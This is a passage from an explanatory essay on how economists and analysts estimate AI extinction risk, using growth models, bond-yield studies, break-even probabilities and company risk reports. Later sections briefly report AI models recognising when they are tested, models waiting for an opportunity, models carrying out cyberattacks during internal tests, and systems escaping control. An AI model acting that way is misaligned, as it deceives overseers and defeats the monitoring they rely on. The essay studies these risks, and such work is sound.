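where the first term is the chance of surviving and u is how much people value their lives at a given level of consumption. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which to stop:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. How fast it rises depends on a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling people's consumption benefits the rich as much as the poor, but when γ is 2, it benefits someone twice as rich only half as much.

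Jones's example has growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year. The middle column of the table shows the results, and the other two columns apply the same formula to different risks.

| | Risk of 0.5% a year | Risk of 1% a year | Risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | use AI for 140 years (50% chance of extinction) | 40 years (33%) | never use it |
| γ = 2 | 11 years (5%) | 4.5 years (4%) | never use it |

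The model shows that people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to accept it, because they value extra wealth differently. But it can't help estimate p(doom), because the annual risk is an input. Jones chose 1% for illustration, and doubling it cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero.

The same is true of Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), which finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases it considers. That result also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner built another such model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They had trouble meeting Cowen's other demand. Journals rejected the paper seven times without sending it out for review, and when one did, a referee complained that its probabilities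 were highly subjective.

Cowen's demand has therefore led to models whose assumptions critics can dispute, but no one has tested these models against data on AI catastrophes, because there are no such data. Economists have far more data on economic growth, and growth matters here because very fast growth would leave little time to make AI safe.

### The argument from growth history

For most of history the world economy hardly grew, and then growth sped up. Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993): more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas. In his model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. His data go back to one million BC and roughly fit this. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, the population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about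 400-fold.

David Roodman, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar curve to estimates of total world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Without the random shocks that Roodman included, the curve is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is output. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is positive, growth accelerates and output becomes infinite after 1/(bg) years, where g is the current growth rate. This is the same kind of curve as the one in the AI 2027 model that reached infinity. Roodman's median date for the explosion was 2047. Since output can't become infinite, he took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and did not treat it as a literal forecast.

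Recent growth doesn't fit the curve. With b at about 0.55, close to Roodman's estimate, a smooth curve that explodes in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but the world economy grew by less than 3% that year. The population growth rate has also halved since the 1960s, even though the population has more than doubled, because people now have fewer children as they become richer. Supporters of the argument reply that AI would restore the old feedback, because a richer world could build more machines that produce ideas, and falling birth rates wouldn't limit the number of machines.

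In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected to the data. Most ancient population figures are little better than guesses, and estimates of output also require guesses about how much each person produced. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC, which implies growth of 0.0045% a year. Growth would have been seven times faster if the true figures were 2 million and 10 million, and zero if both were 5 million. A curve fitted to such numbers may mostly reflect the assumptions of the people who compiled them.

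Garfinkel also pointed out that the evidence fits about as well with a history in which growth was roughly steady for long periods and jumped a few times, most clearly with farming and industry. AI might cause another jump, but on this view there is no smooth acceleration to extrapolate.

The objection greatly weakens Roodman's date. It matters less for the claim that growth would accelerate if machines could replace researchers, because that claim follows from the theory without any figures for 10,000 BC. But the theory also requires that new ideas not become too hard to find.

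### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems improve AI software, and the better systems then improve it further. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the amount of research. Economists usually write

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The larger β is, the more each advance increases the difficulty of finding the next one. A λ below 1 means doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

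The outcome depends on r = λ/β, called the returns to research. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, so growth keeps accelerating, while if r is below 1, each takes longer and growth keeps slowing. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months and β is 1.

| Returns to research (r) | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
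|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months |

If r is 1.2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Real growth would hit some limit first, but by then the software could be more than a thousand times as efficient.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, gives figures from which r works out to about a third for the American economy as a whole and about five for computer chips. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho later studied software and also got mixed results, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

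Economists can observe only how fast research effort and efficiency have grown. When both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The result therefore depends on how research effort is measured. Suppose AI software becomes three times as efficient every year. If research effort means staff, and staff grow by 50% a year, r is 2.7, which implies an explosion. If it means the computing power used for experiments, and that quadruples every year, r is 0.8, which implies a burst that fades.

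Recent acceleration doesn't settle the question either. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, but we would expect such a speedup at any value of r if AI had added a lot of research effort. A low r would show up only later, as a slowdown.

### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips might make little progress. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is computing power, L is the amount of human or AI labor, and both matter equally, research effort is

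R = [½K^s + ½L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose K stays fixed and L increases a thousandfold. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, and no number of extra researchers could raise it further. In that case, an explosion based on software alone would soon stall, however high the returns to research were.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A company that minimizes its costs buys more computing power per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of computing, and σ is the size of this response. Their first estimate was about 2.6, which means that doubling relative wages goes with about six times as much computing power per researcher. That would allow AI labor to replace chips quite easily.

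Whitfill and Wu's second estimate was close to zero. They assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models of the time, and those models have grown enormously. They therefore divided each company's computing power by the size of a leading model to get the number of large experiments it could run. On this measure, companies hardly changed the number of experiments per researcher when the relative costs of labor and computing power changed, so the two have to grow together.

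Which of these answers is right depends on how much AI companies can learn about large models from small experiments. They do learn a lot, but some methods that work at a small scale fail at a larger one. The data come from only four companies and include nothing close to a thousandfold increase in researchers. People can cite the same paper to predict an explosion or to rule one out.

### What interest rates should show

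Cowen also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that real interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal", so investors did not seem to expect extremely rapid growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had already formalized this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

Their idea is that abundance and doom should both push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer more. In the simplest version, the real interest rate is

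i = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is the same number as in Jones's model. If γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate. Stocks are harder to interpret, because growth might raise their price while the risk of extinction lowers it.

Basil Halperin repeated the argument on March 31, 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within its historical range. Halperin concluded that markets were not predicting growth of 30% a year any time soon. He added that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

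The test also provides only weak evidence against moderate estimates of the probability of doom. If a bond has probability q of being worthless when it matures in T years, because everyone is dead or has all they could want, its yearly yield should be higher by about −ln(1 − q)/T.

| Chance that money is worthless by then | Added to 10-year yield | Added to 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
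| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If investors shared Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of doom within a decade, the ten-year yield would be only about one percentage point higher, and Halperin noted that long-term rates had risen about 3.5 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of inflation. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors don't share Yampolskiy's near-certainty of doom, at least within a few decades, but we can't use them to tell whether investors agree with Hubinger or with someone who says 1%.

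It is uncertain even whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it can mean more of the same goods or new ones. If people expect a treatment in 2045 that adds decades to their lives, they have a good reason to save for it, and their saving would push rates down.

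The economist Caleb Maresca has published one model in which AI raises interest rates and another in which it lowers them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people expect the wealthy to own most of the future AI workforce, so they race to build up wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to 10–16%. In a later paper, as described by Blockworks, the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

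### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI, rather than the level of those rates. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, because some outsiders try new models early and markets may take time to react.

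Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after a release. To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates within each year 5,000 times and measured the changes around those dates. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect) was 4% for a window of 15 days on each side and 13% for the 30-day window. A second test with different assumptions gave 8% and 15%.

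They then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around the same time. Yields fell around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, with p-values of 0.7% and 4% on the random-date test. The changes around the other 13 releases were too small to distinguish from chance.

The result is fairly robust for such a small sample, since dropping any single date changes it little. One of those dates is the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude, which came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank moved bond yields for reasons unrelated to AI. A bigger worry is that the windows overlap, because thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days and the whole period has only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but this works fully only if every release affects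 yields in the same way.

Chow and colleagues' theory predicts rising yields, not falling ones, if AI progress makes abundance or doom more likely. When an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". But in the 2026 version, they argue that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because something about these releases moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection to AI.

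Under the simplest theory, each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some mixture of the two. If only the annual chance fell, it fell by 2.93 points over 30 releases, so it must have started at 2.93% or more, which is at least 26% over ten years. Investors are unlikely to have thought the chance was that high in November 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

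Without relying on that theory, they can rule out beliefs about extinction as the full explanation. After human extinction, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one would both be worthless. A change in the chance of extinction should therefore affect both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change for bonds of nine years or longer, though the changes were only marginally significant.

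Several economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields. Maresca proposes that AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, while buyers of safe bonds expect to earn less and so save more. Ricardo Caballero suggests that the gains go to rich households, which save much of what they get and so increase demand for bonds. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of that.

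*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that their makers keep the internal settings secret. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so a general change in beliefs about AI progress should have moved yields in the same direction around both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which is the pattern that Andrews and Farboodi emphasize.

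Stock prices add to the doubt. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of these companies, moved consistently around the releases. If investors were learning something important about the future of AI, we would expect Nvidia's shares to have reacted.

The bond studies have so far weakened the market test. Chow and colleagues made the clear, testable prediction that people who expect transformative AI will push interest rates up. Economists now have respectable models in which such people push rates down, so a low interest rate is weaker evidence of skepticism than it seemed in 2023.

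### Could the market be wrong?

Chow and colleagues acknowledged from the start that low rates could mean either that advanced AI is probably decades away or that markets are badly underestimating it. Investors have misjudged unfamiliar dangers before. The S&P 500 reached a record high on February 19, 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then lost about a third of its value in under five weeks. But investors corrected that mistake within weeks, and they have had years to study AI.

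Halperin cites an episode from February 2026 as evidence that markets look far ahead. Stocks fell after the research firm Citrini published a widely read essay, written as if from June 2028, in which AI destroys so many office jobs that consumer spending collapses. But Halperin also doubted the essay's economics, since somebody has to receive the income from what the machines produce. If the essay did cause the fall, investors were responding to an argument he doubted, which is a reason to trust their judgment about AI less.

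Markets usually correct pricing mistakes because investors can profit from correcting them. An investor who expects an economic boom can sell long-term bonds and buy them back after rates rise. If yields rose by two percentage points, a 30-year bond that pays everything at maturity would lose about 45% of its value. The investor can profit once other people start expecting the boom, even before it happens.

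Someone who expects doom can benefit from the same trade only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the profits. That might never happen if AI systems behaved well until they could win. The pessimist could also borrow money now and spend it, but this has the same problem as a bet on extinction. A 10% risk over ten years justifies only about 1% a year in extra interest, and most people pay more than that on an unsecured loan. Such a pessimist has almost no profitable way to act on the belief, so it may hardly affect bond prices even if many investors share it.

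## What can be decided when the number is this uncertain?

We can't determine from bond prices, surveys or forecasting tournaments whether the risk of extinction from AI is 1% or 10%. Governments still have to decide what to do about AI, and leaving companies alone is one of the options. Economists usually compare options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. When one of the outcomes is extinction, it can dominate the sum even if its probability is small.

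### Eight million lives

In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He has since begun setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed to join its advisory panel despite not knowing how worried to be about extinction, and reports a simple argument for the work. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million:

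0.001 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 million

Here 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Removing a thousandth of a 10% risk would save only 820,000 lives in expectation. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of p(doom), but the reduction can't be larger than the risk, so someone who puts the risk at 0.01% couldn't accept the eight million figure. Nobody has estimated how much mathematicians could reduce the risk, and Gowers presents the 0.1% only as a hypothetical. Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI down would do far more in the short term, but he wants "all hands on deck".

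The institute would have a 0.1% chance of saving everyone and a 99.9% chance of making no difference. This gives an expected eight million lives saved, but with far more uncertainty than a vaccine that reliably saves eight million people.

### Is this Pascal's wager?

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares some arguments about extinction to this wager. If extinction also prevents every possible future life, including simulated ones, the loss is almost unlimited. By this reasoning, preventing extinction should always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is.

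Infinite losses also make it impossible to choose between policies by expected value. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 50% chance, since both are infinite. A project that might prevent extinction might also cause it, for instance by publishing an idea that speeds up AI. Its expected value is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

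The usual reply is that Pascal's wager depends on a minute probability, while people who worry about AI mostly think the risk is 1% or more. A 1% chance of losing 8.2 billion people is 82 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, without counting anyone who hasn't been born. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the arithmetic, and write that a 1% risk of a catastrophe on this scale would call for vastly more spending and for governments to consider stopping AI development. They object that no method supports the 1%. That objection is about evidence, and comparing the estimate to Pascal's wager doesn't strengthen it.

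The comparison applies better to individuals. One researcher might change the risk by one in a billion, which is worth eight lives in expectation, but nobody could tell whether the researcher had raised or lowered the risk. A government that regulates the leading companies has much more influence, so its decisions don't depend on such tiny probabilities.

### The critics' advice

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, but they would reject restrictions on AI development.

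Benthall gives an example of a policy that would pass their test. In one common extinction scenario, AI helps someone design a virus. If such a virus is possible, someone may eventually design it without AI, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should want stronger public health institutions and laws that deter people from making viruses by any method. These measures would save lives even if AI turned out to be harmless, but they would do much less about a system that escaped human control.

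In his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Aryeh Englander also asked whether policies should do more good than harm if the risk is high. The question is fair, because a town that bought only what would be useful without floods would never build a sea wall.

Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that restrictions would increase the risk, but they gave no figures and left the argument for a later essay. They could be right. A country that halted its own research might leave the field to less careful competitors. But their advice depends more on this claim than on the unreliability of p(doom). If restrictions increase the risk, governments should reject them however large the risk is, and especially if it is high. But if restrictions reduce it, the decision again depends on how large it is.

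### Finding the break-even probability

Decision analysts often turn that question around and ask how large the risk would have to be to change the decision. Let p be the probability of extinction without the policy, r the share of that risk the policy would remove, H the harm from extinction and C the policy's cost. The policy is worth its cost if p × r × H is greater than C, so the break-even probability is

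p* = C / (r × H)

Suppose a set of licensing and testing rules would cost the world $10 trillion over a decade, mostly by slowing AI down, and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction in that time. AIRO's rate of $2.2 million per death puts the loss of 8.2 billion people at about $18,000 trillion. A tenth of that is $1,800 trillion, so

p* = 10 / 1,800 ≈ 0.56%

A person who puts the risk at 1%, 10% or 50% should support the rules, and one who puts it at 0.1% should oppose them. This decision therefore doesn't depend on whether the risk is 10% or 50%.

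The answer depends heavily on how well the rules work, as the table of break-even probabilities shows.

| Share of the risk removed | If the rules cost $1 trillion | If they cost $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.06% | 0.56% |
| One-hundredth | 0.56% | 5.6% |
| One-thousandth | 5.6% | 56% |

The rules might also backfire. If they have a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, they cut it by only 2% on average, and the break-even probability rises to 2.8%. If the two chances are equal, no p(doom) is high enough to justify the rules. Estimates of r are at least as speculative as estimates of p, but people argue about them much less.

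The value of H is also open to dispute. Counting future generations could multiply it a millionfold, which would lower the break-even probability by the same factor and bring back Pascal's problem. A government can avoid this by counting only people alive today, and in this example a 1% risk is still decisive.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different difficulty, which is that a risk estimate may already count our efforts to reduce the risk. The chance that an asteroid wipes us out is lower if we include our likely attempts to deflect it, but that lower figure is no reason not to try. Analysts can avoid this mistake by calculating the asteroid risk without any human response. They can't do the same for AI, because without human activity there would be no AI, and companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. The reader concluded that probabilities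 are therefore useless for AI policy. That goes too far, because a government doesn't have to imagine a world with no safety work. It needs two conditional forecasts for the next decade, one with the proposed rules and one without them.

### Policies for many possible futures

When analysts don't trust any figure for p or r, they can use robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed. Water agencies in the American West have used it to plan for droughts. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures, without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails badly, then try to change the policy to prevent those failures.

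An example shows how this differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Suppose a public health program brings a net benefit of $0.5 trillion even if AI is harmless, and also removes a hundredth of any risk of extinction from AI. The table compares the program's net benefit, in trillions of dollars, with that of the $10 trillion rules, assuming the rules remove a tenth of the risk.

| Policy | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
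|---|---|---|---|
| Public health program | +0.5 | +2.3 | +18.5 |
| Rules that slow AI down | −9.8 | +8 | +170 |

The public health program passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it is worth having in every column. But a government that chose it over the rules would be about $150 trillion worse off if the risk were 10%, while a government that chose the rules would be at most about $10 trillion worse off. A common approach is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss of this kind, called regret, is smallest. That policy is the rules if we include the 10% column and the public health program if we leave it out. So the analyst still has to make a judgment about probability, which is whether a 10% risk is plausible enough to include.

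A government could, however, adopt both policies. It could start the public health program at once and pass a law that brings in the rules only when a specified warning sign appears. This would cost little if the risk turned out to be negligible, but someone has to be able to recognize the warning sign in time.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company expects self-improving AI to start becoming a concern when progress reaches double its earlier pace. In August it reported, with less confidence than before, that progress had not yet reached that pace. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found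 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a law had depended on that threshold, the company and its outside evaluator might have disagreed about whether the law was in force.

### Who has to prove what

Taleb objects to averaging costs and benefits when one of the possible outcomes is ruin. In a 2014 paper about genetically modified crops, he and four colleagues argued that harm which can spread everywhere and can't be undone needs a stricter rule than harm which stays local. Under this precautionary rule, people who want to do something that could cause ruin must first show that it is safe. Someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will probably be ruined eventually. If each new generation of AI systems carried a 1% risk of extinction, the combined risk over fifty generations would be about 40%, and extinction would end the benefits of all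 the earlier generations.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, and not why they might underestimate it, because people use high estimates to argue for limiting others' freedom. They add that underestimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people ever used low estimates to justify restrictions. But a company that releases a powerful system because it thinks the risk is low also exposes other people to the consequences of a disputed belief without their consent.

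When neither side has good evidence, the outcome depends on which of these rules a government adopts. The precautionary rule is weak because people can imagine a route to ruin from almost anything, including giving up AI. For example, a future pandemic might kill people whom an AI-designed vaccine would have saved. Taleb and his colleagues reply that the rule covers only harm that can spread through a whole system, and they leave nuclear power mostly to ordinary risk management because reactor accidents are more local. An AI system that could copy itself across the internet would be a good candidate for the precautionary rule, but a chatbot that gives bad tax advice would not. Current systems fall between the two, so governments would still need evidence about what these systems can do.

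### How engineers assess reactors

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, as Carlsmith did. They start with an event such as a broken pipe and work out what happens if each safety system works or fails. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken pipe each year, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building then fails 1 time in 10. The chance of a radioactive release by this route is 1 in a million per year. Carlsmith had to guess his probabilities, but engineers can test pumps and valves and have records of how often they fail.

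They also have to allow for safety systems failing together. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 times. If 5% of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood, both will fail about once in 1,700 times.

Risk assessments can be too optimistic even with good data. The first major assessment of reactor safety, which the American government published in 1975, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of nearly 15,000 years and at least five had melted down, or about one for every 3,000 years of operation. The comparison is a little unfair, because the assessment covered only two American designs and one of the five reactors was at Chernobyl. Three others were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami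 knocked out the backup power for several reactors.

AI companies could use parts of this method now. They can tell a model to misbehave, measure how often their monitoring catches it, and check whether the monitors tend to miss the same things. They have no comparable way to measure how often a future model would try to take power, the equivalent of the broken pipe. Unlike a pump, a model may also recognize that it is being tested. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may do this more often than the company believes.

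### When a company calls the risk low

That report, published in August, judged that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent security incidents, after its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. "Low" is also an estimate of probability, so anyone who makes it should have to justify it, just as Hubinger should have to justify 10%.

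Anthropic builds its case from eight main claims, most of which are about likelihood. One is that undetected, severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 5% instead, the chance is 2%. That fivefold difference could easily change whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

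In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

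The review was "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and his colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

If the models were judged safe mainly because they weren't very capable, that conclusion won't last long. At METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, time horizons would have grown by a factor of about two and a half between mid-July and early December. A reactor doesn't become more powerful between inspections, but a company that relies on limited capability has to make its safety case again for each new model.

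METR had reached similar verdicts before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. One problem was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. The sample was too small, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

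A short period without incidents is weak evidence of safety. In another review of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) relied partly on several weeks of use without a major incident. Suppose there were six such weeks. Even if the chance of a major incident had been 39% a week, there would have been about a 5% chance of six weeks without one. The lack of incidents would also be little help in judging whether the model was waiting for a better opportunity.

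Companies can miss problems for much longer than that. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The company hadn't noticed the gap at the time, and it affected protection against chemical and biological weapons. An assessment made during those months would have counted on a safeguard that was partly missing.

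Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about safety are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. On this view, outside evaluators should spend less time checking companies' claims and more time producing evidence, and should publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

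Anthropic's redactions show why that is difficult. The company kept most of the key evidence out of METR's report on its research speed-up, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about the risk.
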